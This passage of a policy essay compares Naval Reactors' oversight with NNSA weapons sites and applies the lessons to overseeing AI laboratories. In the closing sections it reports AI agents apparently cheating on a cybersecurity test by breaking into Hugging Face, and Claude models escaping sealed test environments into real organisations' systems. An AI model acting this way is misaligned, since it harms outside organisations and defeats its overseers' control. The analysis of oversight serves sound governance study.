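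These interests could have made the panel too ready to recommend that officials trust contractors more. It did recommend fewer separate budget lines, which would give NNSA and its contractors more freedom to move money. But the panel was not entirely one-sided, since it included Gregory Jaczko, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The National Academies' panel had industry connections too. The member list in its *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* includes a Boeing employee and a retired Livermore employee. Few people understand nuclear weapons management without having worked in or near it, so some conflict of interest is probably unavoidable.

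The agreement among panels is also much weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be, because each panel read its predecessors' reports and interviewed many of the same kinds of people. Augustine and Mies had about 50 earlier studies to draw on, most of which reached similar conclusions, and Thornberry told them that nothing in their testimony was new.

Interviews are good evidence of frustration and can reveal problems that don't appear in official records, but they do little to show whether a different structure would work better. The panels' most useful contributions are therefore facts that others can check, such as who has to approve an order or how many offices do the same job.

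### Did NNSA ever have real autonomy?

Supporters of an independent agency can reply that NNSA's failure doesn't show whether autonomy works, because NNSA never had much. When President Clinton signed the law in 1999, he directed the Secretary of Energy, Bill Richardson, to perform the administrator's duties himself. Richardson then gave existing department officials second jobs in NNSA. Congress banned these double appointments a year later, but the agency had started under the officials it was supposed to be separate from.

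The department continued to control NNSA's rules. In 2014 a board of officials from across the department reviewed new policies and orders, and if they couldn't agree, the Deputy Secretary decided. NNSA and the department also each had their own offices for law, personnel, security, safety and public affairs. The Department of Energy (2017) listed 35 federal posts in NNSA's information office and 113 in the department's.

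NNSA's weapons side therefore copied only some of the naval arrangements.

| Arrangement | Naval Reactors | Weapons side of NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Separate status in law | Yes | Yes |
| General exemption from the department's orders | Yes | No |
| Fixed term for its head | Eight years | None |
| Responsibility for safety | Same managers as the technical work | Split between managers and support staff, according to the 2014 panel |
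| Contractor's fee | Fixed | Often depends on a rating |

The reply is largely right about the history. NNSA's record shows that separate legal status wasn't enough to reproduce the naval result, but it can't show how a truly independent agency would have performed. In 2009 a bipartisan commission on nuclear strategy recommended creating one.

Full autonomy may still not have solved the problem. NNSA's projects suffered from poor cost estimates, too little study of alternatives, and weak project management. Mies told Congress that the Secretary could fix these without help from Congress or the White House. The Office of Science, with no special autonomy, managed its projects well enough to leave GAO's high-risk list in 2009. Naval Reactors had all the autonomy that NNSA lacked, but its spent fuel building went further over its approved budget than any of the 16 major NNSA projects with baselines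 in mid-2025.

Even the 2009 commission warned that a new reporting structure would not end NNSA's problems. It blamed much of the micromanagement on the attitudes of federal staff. An independent agency would probably have started with many of the same people.

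## Which structural differences explain the contrast

NNSA's record suggests that separate legal status isn't enough to produce good oversight. Naval Reactors differs from the weapons programme in many other ways, and experts tend to credit most of them at once. In testimony to Congress in June 2014, Ronald O'Rourke, a naval specialist at the Congressional Research Service, attributed the programme's success "in part" to a clear mission, total responsibility for it, a high-ranking director with a long term, central control of suppliers, and a flat organisation whose staff understood the technology they bought. He also credited strict quality control, detailed procedures, and careful selection and training (House Armed Services Committee, *Case Studies in DOD Acquisition*, 2015).

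O'Rourke chose Naval Reactors as one of seven Navy programmes that worked, so his list can't show whether failed programmes had the same features.

A government could put some of the likely causes in place. It could hire engineers able to judge the work, inspect constantly, require reports of trivial faults, appoint a director for a long term, and make one office responsible for the product from design to disposal. It could give that product to a customer whose crews live beside it. Other likely causes come from the work itself or its history: a narrow and mature technology, smaller scale, steadier funding, and less contamination inherited from the 1940s and 1950s.

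Comparing Naval Reactors with the weapons sites can't separate these causes, because nearly all of them favour Naval Reactors. Differences within each system are more useful, because Naval Reactors has done some jobs much better than others under the same law and the same kind of director, and the weapons sites have had some successes.

### Engineers who can judge the work

If the government's technical knowledge matters to oversight, Naval Reactors should perform best in the fields its engineers know best. The record fits this prediction. The agency's oversight was strongest on reactors and radiation, weaker on asbestos and chemical waste, and poor on the concrete foundation of the spent fuel building.

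Admiral Rickover built up this knowledge deliberately. Charles Yang writes in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* that Rickover made each officer and engineer he hired follow a study plan in metallurgy, physics and chemistry. The plan and visits to nuclear sites took 854 hours, or 16 hours a week for about a year. Rickover also helped create a one-year reactor course at Oak Ridge, which soon produced about 100 graduates a year. Westinghouse and General Electric sent their own people to the same course as his staff, which gave the overseers the same technical grounding as the contractors.

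The early production of zirconium, a metal that protects reactor fuel without blocking neutrons, allows a rare comparison of two overseers. In 1949 there was only about enough purified zirconium in the world to fill a shoebox. A division of the Atomic Energy Commission that Rickover didn't control hired companies to make more, but they were slow to increase production. After a year of delay, Rickover got permission to have Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory make the metal, with help from the federal Bureau of Mines. He invited companies to bid for the work only after Bettis had succeeded.

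Yang's *Rickover's Lessons* presents this as evidence that Rickover's close supervision worked. The evidence is suggestive, but Yang admires Rickover, and the producer changed at the same time as the overseer, so Bettis may simply have been better at the job than the earlier companies.

The overseers' lack of knowledge clearly did some harm at the weapons sites. A competent chemist would have questioned the word "organic" in the Los Alamos waste procedure. But engineers who oversee a contractor also need the authority to make it act. The Los Alamos field office understood the tritium facility's safety documents well enough to criticise them in detail, but couldn't get the laboratory to respond.

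Acquisition Talk's *Why aren't more acquisition offices run like Naval Reactors?* (2021), a commentary on defence purchasing, argues that leaders can't delegate decisions to a purchasing office unless it has technical experts at every level. On this view, more independence would have helped NNSA little without better engineers.

### Inspection and small faults

Constant inspection should reveal bad practices before they cause an accident, so serious failures should be more common where inspection is less thorough. Naval Reactors' lapses fit this prediction. Government staff inspected radiation work every day, and doses were low. Knolls controlled asbestos less tightly than radiation, and workers breathed too much of it in 1986. On the spent fuel building, Naval Reactors left routine quality audits to Fluor, and contractors took years to correct some faults.

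Between 1986 and 1990, Knolls greatly tightened its asbestos rules and procedures. Asbestos was no easier to handle in 1990 than in 1986, and Naval Reactors had the same legal powers throughout, so the improvement came from closer control of the work.

The effect of reporting trivial faults is harder to evaluate, because nobody has tested Naval Reactors' theory that correcting such faults prevents serious ones. The failures at the weapons sites provide some indirect support. Operators at Savannah River didn't tell their managers about trouble restarting a reactor, and supervisors at Los Alamos told workers to wait until foaming drums settled down. In both cases, people saw a warning sign, but nobody who could interpret it learned of it.

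But the Knolls demolition and the break-in at Y-12 showed that having federal staff nearby wasn't enough. Rickover worried that representatives who lived near a contractor would start to take its side. According to Yang, Rickover told one representative not to have dinner with the contractor's people or even let their dogs become friendly.

### How a bonus can reduce safety

The naval laboratories' fixed fee may also have helped inspection work, because a bonus for finishing one task on time can make a contractor neglect others that the government finds harder to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) models this problem.

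In a simple version, a manager divides her effort between production, *p*, and safety, *s*. The government can measure production but not safety. It pays her a fixed salary, *F*, plus a bonus of *b* for each unit of production. She chooses *p* and *s* to maximise

*F* + *bp* − *C*(*p* + *s*),

where *C* is the personal cost of her total effort. She doesn't mind working up to a certain point, so she will do some work for the salary alone. Without a bonus, she has no reason to prefer one task to the other and will follow the government's instructions. With any bonus for production, she gains by moving all her effort from safety to production. If the work is worthless without safety, the best bonus is therefore zero.

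Suppose the manager will work 40 hours a week for her salary. Each hour of production is worth $1,000 to the government, but only if she matches it with an hour of safety work. For an extra $50 an hour, she will work 45 hours.

| Pay | Safety hours | Production hours | Value of the work | Value after paying the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 20 | 20 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Salary plus $50 per production hour | 0 | 45 | $0 | −$2,250 |
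| Salary plus $50 per hour of either task, with an inspector checking both | 22.5 | 22.5 | $22,500 | $20,250 |

The production bonus makes the manager work harder and ruins the result. Inspection solves the problem because it lets the government reward both tasks equally. But the improvement over a plain salary is only $250 a week, which wouldn't pay for the inspector. The simplest solution in this example is to drop the bonus.

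A manager on a fixed salary may still favour production because she wants to please a customer or win the next contract. Inspection is then worth much more, since she might neglect safety even without a bonus. The naval laboratories face such pressures too, because although Fluor's fee was fixed, the government could choose whether to extend its contract after five years.

The two tasks don't always compete so directly. If the government measures production perfectly and can't measure safety, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is

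*b* = *V*ₚ − *kV*ₛ,

where *V*ₚ and *V*ₛ are the values of a little more production and a little more safety effort. The number *k* shows how strongly the tasks compete for the manager's effort. If *V*ₚ is 100 and *V*ₛ is 150, the best bonus is 100 when the tasks don't compete at all (*k* = 0), but only 25 when *k* is one half. If doing one task makes the other easier, *k* is negative and the bonus should be higher than 100.

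The model also explains why strict rules and fixed pay often go together. When an employer can't measure good work, it can restrict the worker's other activities rather than pay for results. Naval Reactors combined a fixed fee with detailed procedures, which is consistent with the model.

The evidence that fees caused the weapons sites' problems is weaker. The fees at Rocky Flats depended on officials' ratings rather than the number of finished parts, so an official who knew the plant could have deducted money for poor safety. The model fits the Los Alamos drums and the Knolls demolition better, because both had measurable deadlines and important safety checks were skipped or missing. But a deadline can create pressure under any kind of fee, and the investigations don't show that the fee was responsible.

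Holmstrom and Milgrom drew their supporting evidence mainly from commerce. For instance, electronics firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure. This supports the general theory but is weak evidence about nuclear laboratories.

Measurement can also fail when people learn to raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher who gave her students answers to a state test to improve her own rating. The cheating at Charleston was similar, because examination scores were used to judge knowledge of the reactor. Watching someone operate the plant is a better check of that knowledge than reading a score.

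### One office and one director

A single responsible office should reduce confusion over approvals and make it harder to shift blame. The weapons sites had no such office, and the Los Alamos field office and the Carlsbad office each missed a chance to stop the dangerous drum.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory partly supports putting a single office in charge of both production and safety. In their model, one person should be responsible for each task, but an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. This would separate production from safety, and the 2014 panel blamed roughly that separation for NNSA's troubles.

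The disagreement depends on whether safety is a separate task. A reactor operator who follows a shutdown procedure is running the machine and keeping it safe at the same time, so dividing these responsibilities makes little sense. A safety review of a shuttle design is easier to separate from managing the launch schedule, so NASA had a better reason to create an independent authority. The case for putting both responsibilities under one office is therefore stronger for operating reactors than for dangerous work where safety is easier to separate.

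Naval Reactors also held several people responsible for the same fault, although one director was responsible for the whole programme. According to Yang, when corrosion fouled some reactor valves, Rickover blamed the officer responsible for valves, the safety engineer, the submarine's project officer and the representative at the site.

Rickover also held positions in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so when one refused a request, he could say it was a priority for the other. His successors still work for two departments. Some of the programme's independence may come from this arrangement, which NNSA never had.

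The evidence gives much less support to making the same office responsible for disposal as well. Naval Reactors often put off demolishing its buildings, even though having to demolish them eventually should have given it a reason to plan. It made faster progress only after bringing in Environmental Management.

A director's long term could also help by giving the director enough time to finish slow repairs. Yang quotes Rickover's belief that "complex jobs cannot be accomplished effectively with transients". But Naval Reactors left gaps in its safety documents open for about six years despite its directors' long terms. On the weapons side, the National Academies saw NNSA's governance improve under an administrator who served for less than three years.

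The naval programme received good audits both under Rickover and after he left, so it didn't depend entirely on its founder. But the law has given every director since him an eight-year term. There is no period of short terms to compare with, so it is impossible to say how much long tenure contributes.

### Crews who live beside the reactor

Submarine crews live close to the reactor and quickly notice when it doesn't work. Rickover communicated directly with every nuclear submarine commander, according to Yang, so complaints from sea could reach the person responsible for the design. The weapons laboratories get no such reports because the military hopes never to use the weapons they design.

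If this matters, we would expect Naval Reactors to be most careful about things that could hurt a crew or stop a ship, and less careful about everything else. This fits its good record on reactors and its neglect of old buildings. But the people exposed to asbestos at Kesselring in 1986 were Navy personnel, and the new spent fuel building fell behind schedule even though the Navy needed it.

NASA's record is another reason to doubt that the danger to sailors explains Naval Reactors' better oversight. Astronauts depended on the shuttle at least as much as sailors depend on a reactor, and NASA still lost two crews. Danger to a crew gives managers a strong reason to care, but it doesn't help them judge which technical warnings are serious.

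### High-reliability theory and its critics

Researchers disagree more broadly about how much any organisation can do to prevent accidents. High-reliability theory is the optimistic view. Its researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, which seemed to have few accidents for such hazardous work. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) lists features the researchers thought these organisations shared, including technical expertise, stable processes, attention to problems and a habit of learning from them.

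Naval Reactors fits much of this description. Acquisition Talk's *Creating high-reliability organizations in the Department of Defense* (2020) quotes the analyst Mark Mandeles, who adds rigorous selection, continual training and giving authority to experts to the description, and uses Rickover's nuclear navy as an example.

But according to the theory, rigid rules can also stifle expertise, and workers may have to get around foolish rules to stay safe. Naval Reactors insisted on following procedure and required a report even when a student pulled the wrong fuse. Its record therefore supports the theory's case for training and attention to small faults better than its case for improvisation.

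In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic. He developed his theory after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, in which much of a reactor's core melted. He argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody can predict. If the parts are also tightly coupled, one failure spreads before operators understand it. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because good management can't remove the cause.

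Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can themselves cause accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an example at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar ideas to nuclear weapons. He searched declassified archives and found close calls behind an apparently excellent safety record. In a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, he explains that backup devices often share a hidden weakness, that failures spread quickly, and that people's self-interest keeps organisations from learning from near-accidents.

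The Charleston cheating fits Sagan's argument well. Several layers of supervision accepted the same unreliable examination results, and people who knew about the cheating kept quiet to protect themselves. But GAO's auditors had access to classified naval records in 1991 and found no hidden accident that had damaged reactor fuel, though they read only some of the incident reports.

The prototypes' accident record is too short to settle the dispute. Even if fuel-damaging accidents happened about once every 1,000 reactor-years, however good the management, the prototypes would have had a 78 per cent chance of having none.

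Leveson and colleagues think normal accident theory and high reliability theory are both too vague to test. The close calls Sagan documented could show that the United States was lucky, or that its safeguards worked. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex some systems were partly from how often they failed, which would make his argument circular. He also classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as especially accident-prone, although no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion and airliners rarely crash.

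Their criticism of high-reliability theory bears more directly on the naval laboratories. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers keep aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. The theory's researchers wrote that people in the organisations they studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". These organisations may have been reliable because they understood their work well.

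By contrast, NASA granted waivers that let the space shuttle fly even though engineers hadn't fully resolved a possible problem. Dulac and colleagues report that NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for the shuttle's most critical parts, of which there were over 4,000.

Strict compliance is safe only when someone competent has checked the instructions. At Los Alamos, the workers who packed the drum with wheat-based litter were following their written procedure. The mistake was in the procedure, so better discipline wouldn't have helped. Checking instructions is easier for a reactor that has run for years than for a mixture of old chemical waste.

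### Narrow work and familiar machines

A mature technology should make safety and cost easier to control. This explanation fits the cost record well, since Naval Reactors and Environmental Management both struggled with unfamiliar buildings, while Environmental Management did well with routine demolition.

In 2014 the Navy's Virginia-class submarines were arriving ahead of schedule and at a lower cost than before. In his testimony, O'Rourke gave much of the credit to finishing more of the design before construction, setting modest requirements, and reusing technology from earlier submarines. The builders of Hanford's waste treatment plant had done nearly the opposite.

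Naval Reactors' work is narrow as well as mature. Acquisition Talk notes that naval reactors are fairly self-contained and that the programme had to coordinate with only three classes of ship then in development or production. The commentary warns that an equally closed organisation would work badly for communications or weapons that must connect with many other systems.

Mature technology doesn't fully explain the contrast. Savannah River's reactors had run since the 1950s, yet operators there kept a problem from their managers. Los Alamos lost files and marked corrective actions as closed without proof, which had little to do with the difficulty of handling plutonium. Naval reactor technology was also immature at first. In 1949, Rickover's engineers had to choose between water and liquid metal as a coolant, and he had General Electric and Westinghouse develop one design each. The best safety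 evidence comes from much later, so it can't show how well the system managed those early risks.

### Size, money and old contamination

Smaller sites should be easier to know well. In 1990 Naval Reactors had about 300 engineers for two laboratories with some 4,800 employees, or one engineer for every 16 employees. Around 2020 the weapons laboratories and plants had one federal employee of any kind for every 29 contractor employees. The figures come from different decades, and the naval engineers had duties beyond the laboratories, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

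Size alone doesn't seem to be decisive. The demolition project at Knolls was small and had its own field office, yet it spread contamination.

Steadier funding could also help, because it lets contractors keep experienced staff and maintain their buildings. Officials at the weapons sites often blamed slow corrections on a lack of money. They had an interest in saying so, but the Los Alamos field office's shortage of inspectors suggests the problem was real.

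However, not all of Naval Reactors' funding has been steady. Its spending on the spent fuel building has risen sharply, and it plans to cut cleanup spending before increasing it again. NNSA's construction overruns have grown even as its budget has increased. A proper test would compare each programme's planned and actual budgets over several decades and see whether safety problems followed cuts.

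Inherited contamination is easier to assess. It explains most of the difference in cleanup costs, because making plutonium produced far more waste than testing reactors did. It also made some current work more dangerous. The Los Alamos drum contained waste from earlier plutonium work, and the Knolls demolition involved a building from the 1940s.

Old waste made these accidents possible, but poor planning and supervision let workers mix it with wheat and let a demolition crew crush contaminated equipment without the planned protective coating.

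### Ranking the causes

The table ranks explanations for the naval laboratories' better record by how well the evidence supports them. It combines technical knowledge and inspection because Naval Reactors has always relied on both.

| Rank | Cause | What it may explain | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowledgeable government engineers who inspect closely | Safe reactor work and low doses | Fairly strong, because Naval Reactors did worse where it lacked them |
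| 2 | Narrow, mature technology | Much of the cost record and part of the safety record | Fairly strong for cost, moderate for safety |
| 3 | Less inherited contamination | Lower cleanup costs | Strong for cleanup costs, weak for current safety |
| 4 | One office responsible for operation and safety | Faster decisions and clearer responsibility | Moderate, mostly from confusion at the weapons sites |
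| 5 | Crews who live beside the product | Close attention to reactors | Weak, with several exceptions |
| 6 | Fixed fee | Less pressure to neglect safety | Good theory but little direct evidence |
| 7 | Director with a long term | Patience with slow problems | Weak |
| 8 | Smaller scale | Better knowledge of each site | Weak |
| 9 | Steadier funding | Fewer interruptions | Almost untested |

The order of the top two differences is debatable. Knowledge and inspection rank above mature technology because asbestos control at Knolls improved when inspection and procedures did, without any change in the technology. Savannah River's reactors were also badly supervised even though they were familiar. But someone mainly interested in construction costs could reasonably put mature technology first.

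A cause can rank low and still be important. The director's long term might allow Naval Reactors to recruit good engineers and support them when they stop work. If so, the engineers would get credit in the audits for something that depended on the director.

Some causes can't be separated because they have always occurred together at Naval Reactors. The programme has never had expert engineers without a powerful director, or a short-term director with the same legal authority. Reactors are also both the technology it knows best and the part of its work that matters most to crews, so good results with reactors could be due to either familiarity or importance to crews.

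Federal reviewers at Los Alamos found faults but couldn't get them fixed, while overseers near the Knolls demolition missed the important faults. Each case suggests that one part of the naval system is not enough without the others. Together they do little to separate the effect of overseers' knowledge from that of inspection, and neither shows which part of the system matters most.

The spent fuel building project is the closest thing to a test of these explanations within Naval Reactors. It had the same powerful director, single responsible office and fixed-fee contractor as the reactor work but still went badly, which suggests that those three features are not sufficient. The project lacked both close government inspection and a familiar technology, so it is unclear from this case which of the two would have saved it.

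## What a government AI project run through private laboratories could reproduce

### Proposals for a public project

Private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop the most capable AI systems, and no federal office supervises them as Naval Reactors supervises Bettis and Knolls. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all intellectual work at least as well as people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would eventually run such a project.

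*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without arguing for or against it. The companies involved could stay private. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can compel companies to accept contracts for national defence, and might be able to restrict computing power so that nobody could train a large model outside the project. It is disputed whether the law goes that far, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

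She proposes seven safety features, including reporting duties for technical staff, agreed thresholds for stopping work, specialised internal auditors, and a board that can block the training of new models. Some of these resemble naval practice, but she doesn't mention Naval Reactors in her summary of them. She models urgent warnings on CRITIC, a system for sending intelligence to the White House, which cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. Anthropic has compared its own outside evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The naval example seems to have had little influence on her proposals or Anthropic's comparison.

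The government could also buy particular systems under contract, require approval for large training runs, or station officials in the laboratories, all without setting up a single project. It would still need people able to judge the work in each case.

### Which causes could be reproduced

The table groups the likely causes of the naval laboratories' better record by how an AI project could obtain them. It lists the legal right to inspect separately from the engineers who inspect, because Congress can grant that right much faster than anyone can train the engineers.

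| Likely cause | Could an AI project have it? |
|---|---|
| Right to inspect closely | Yes, by law |
| One office responsible for operation and safety | Yes, by law |
| Director with a long term | Yes, by law |
| Fixed fee | Yes, by contract, but commercial sales would weaken it |
| Steadier funding | Yes, if Congress commits money years ahead |
| Little inherited contamination | Yes, since the laboratories have no buried nuclear waste |
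| Government engineers who can judge the work | Only after years of hiring and training |
| Smaller scale | Partly, since the companies are growing fast |
| Users who live beside the product | Partly, since users may not notice hidden faults |
| Narrow, mature technology | No, not while the technology changes so quickly |

The causes of Naval Reactors' better oversight that are easiest to copy are mostly those with the weakest evidence behind them. Congress could pass a law next year giving the director of an AI project an eight-year term and direct access to the President. But a law could not produce several hundred experienced inspectors, and no amount of money would make the technology mature.

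### Contractors with other customers

If Naval Reactors is dissatisfied with Fluor, it can hire another company and keep the buildings, the prototypes and most of the workforce. But an AI company that lost its contract could keep its models, staff and computing capacity.

An AI company may not own the computing capacity it uses. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Google about $114.5 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Federal inspectors might therefore need access to data centres whose owners have no contract with the project.

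The government could reproduce the naval arrangement by building its own data centres and insisting on owning the models it paid for, but this would cost far more. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, come to $900.9 billion, about 30 times the value of the two ten-year naval contracts that Fluor won in 2018.

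Commercial sales also weaken the case for a fixed fee. Fluor's fee gives it no reason to hurry at the expense of safety. But Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each paid it at least $100,000 over the previous year. A better model brings in more sales whatever the government pays. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, these extra sales would act as a production bonus that the government couldn't cancel.

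The threat of losing the contract would also be weak. The Department of Energy's contract for the naval laboratories costs an estimated $1.7 billion a year, about 4 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 rate. The government could forbid commercial use of the models it paid for, but the company might then assign its best people to the products it could sell.

Having many customers helps because they complain when a product fails, much as submarine crews do. Anthropic's engineers also depend on their own product, since Claude wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. They would soon notice if it wrote bad code, but would be less likely to notice if it was hiding something from them.

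### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators have often had limited access, limited information and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised "embedded evaluators" who would work inside the companies, more like resident inspectors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said these evaluators would have "employee-like access".

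Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. In October it gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The team can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

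Anthropic and OpenAI didn't offer such freedom at first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relies on unnamed sources, says that on 5 October both were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment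 for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, all much narrower than Altman's promise:

- Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
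- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He welcomes the agreements as a first step but doesn't think they fulfil Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the auditors had to, given Altman's promise.

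The limits on talking to staff are particularly damaging. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The evaluators also can't read the company's internal messages, and they can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

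The company has good reason to keep unverified rumours out of a published report. But GAO's auditors at Knolls invited workers to contact them without going through their managers, and an approved list would have defeated the purpose.

Even METR's arrangement at Anthropic lacks the naval field offices' most useful power, which was to make the contractor correct a fault. METR can only report what it finds. Anthropic's comparison of METR to bank examiners is too generous, because bank examiners work for regulators with legal authority over the bank. But the public rarely saw what naval inspectors found. A government project could have both federal inspectors who can require corrections and outside evaluators who can publish their findings.

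In an earlier review, separate from the embedded programme, METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also concluded that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. Outsiders could not have discovered this from public information alone.

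They can't fully check it either, because Anthropic redacted many of the details. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. The second reason is serious and would also apply to a government project. Federal inspectors with security clearances could read the details without publishing them, but the public would again have to trust the inspectors.

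### What counts as an incident

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed and entered the systems of real organisations. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleged in the lawsuit that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

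The companies' disclosures differ from naval incident reports in what triggers them. A prototype crew had to report even a wrongly pulled fuse, whereas the public heard about the AI breaches because agents had entered other organisations' systems. An equivalent rule for AI would require a report whenever an agent tried a forbidden web address or a password it hadn't been given, even if the attempt failed.

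The nine naval prototypes together averaged about eight such reports a week, but AI companies could generate far more. If a company's agents carried out a million tasks a day and departed from their instructions in one task out of 10,000, there would be 100 incidents a day. If each took an engineer two hours to investigate, the company would need 25 engineers working eight-hour days on nothing else.

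AI companies have one advantage here, because software can record nearly everything an agent does, but reading it all is difficult. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. They warned that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

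The three investigators, two from METR and one from another non-profit, at first had two days at OpenAI's offices but eventually got six. Resident inspectors would have known the company's systems before anything went wrong. METR has since proposed that investigators of such incidents be able to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour.

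The law could require companies to report small faults, but it would also have to address their fear of doing so, since a company with a long record of incidents might look worse in court, or to investors, than one that kept no record. An AI project could legally protect reports of minor faults, provided that companies couldn't use that protection to hide serious ones.

### The White House accord

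On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to set up internal controls and teams to run them, work with independent outside auditors, and have an independent committee oversee the teams. In October Trump announced a federal task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, so it isn't mainly a safety inspectorate.

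Most of the accord was still a plan in early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed on when they met the task force on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for setting up controls that stop models from entering other systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee should have met to review compliance. OpenAI says its four November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

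The companies may hire their auditors a month before they have settled the standards, which could cause trouble. The auditors could end up like the field offices at Hanford and Idaho, which declared their contractors' assurance systems effective without having defined "effective."

The accord also resembles those assurance systems more than it resembles Naval Reactors. Under the accord, the company checks itself, pays an outside party to check it again, and reports to its own board. Clayton's task force could ask hard questions at meetings, but the accord places no federal inspectors in the laboratories. The naval laboratories inspected themselves too, but Naval Reactors' field offices also conducted hundreds of audits a year.

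The companies' voluntary commitments also have limits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi's commentary on the company's share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. That condition is understandable for a company with competitors. A single government project could remove some of the competitive pressure at home, though it might still race against other countries.

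### How many inspectors, and at what pay

According to GAO's 1991 figures, Naval Reactors had about 300 engineers for some 4,800 laboratory employees, or one for every 16. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). At the naval ratio, the government would need about 331 engineers for Anthropic alone. METR's team at Anthropic has six people, or one for every 883 employees.

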